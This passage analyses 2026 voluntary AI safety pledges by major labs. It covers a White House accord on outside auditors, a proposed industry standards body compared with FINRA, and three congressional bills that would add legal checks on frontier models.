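California's SB 53 requires companies to publish and to be truthful, but it doesn't require an outside check. The accord promises one, but the results go to the company's board. None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

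The accord that top tech firms signed on AI development creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories left open turning the steps into law later.

The original accord had no dates. On 3 December, the White House announced several after officials met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

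| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house safety monitoring team, a contract with an outside auditor, and a public plan with dates for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, a first compliance review by independent board members |

The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The order of the dates is also odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor would test it against. This could work well if the auditor helps spot gaps in the standards, but an auditor who helps write them will find it harder to criticise them later.

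The pledges leave many details to the companies. In the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies agree to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The published terms don't set a level of assurance or limit an auditor's financial ties to the company. A report in January that a lab has met the deadline will therefore show only that it has hired an auditor.

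### The proposed standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want the industry to write some of the missing standards itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July 2026, calling for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

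Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards authority for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration.

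The comparison with FINRA is weak because the new body would have no government supervision and its enforcement powers are still undecided. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law, a federal agency supervises it, and it can fine its members or expel them from the business. If a lab could leave the new body whenever it disliked a result, the body would have little power over the labs that most needed oversight.

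The AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up would still address gaps. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, lists four planned tasks: supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, specifying how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certifying auditors. The working group hasn't decided whether the organization should test models itself, which might duplicate the work of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

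Certification could do the most good, because the White House accord doesn't define who counts as an auditor. But it also creates a conflict of interest, since the labs would be helping to decide who may audit them. Candidates under discussion for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. 李 notes that the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

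Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against an industry-created standards body (Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has also opposed new AI oversight. Bill Gates, by contrast, objects that self-regulation isn't enough.

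Gomez has a point that the founders could set thresholds that burden their rivals. So far, though, the plan would leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, so the founders would bear most of the early burden. The danger to rivals would grow if customers or governments later required the body's approval for doing business.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can find flaws but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Better standards alone can't fix this problem. One of the tools needed is a duty to correct what the testers find.

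### Bills that would add a legal check

Three bills in Congress would impose that duty. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The bills differ on who does the checking. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations. MONITOR would require approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. In September, OpenAI backed the original FRONTIER Act, which would have required labs to embed outside evaluators. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies, so labs couldn't choose a lenient assessor. These evaluators would test models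 before internal use as well as before release, which would cover the stage where the Hugging Face break-in happened.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three and think its biggest problem is its timetable. The government could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If major models keep appearing about every 110 days, labs would release about five generations before those measures took effect.
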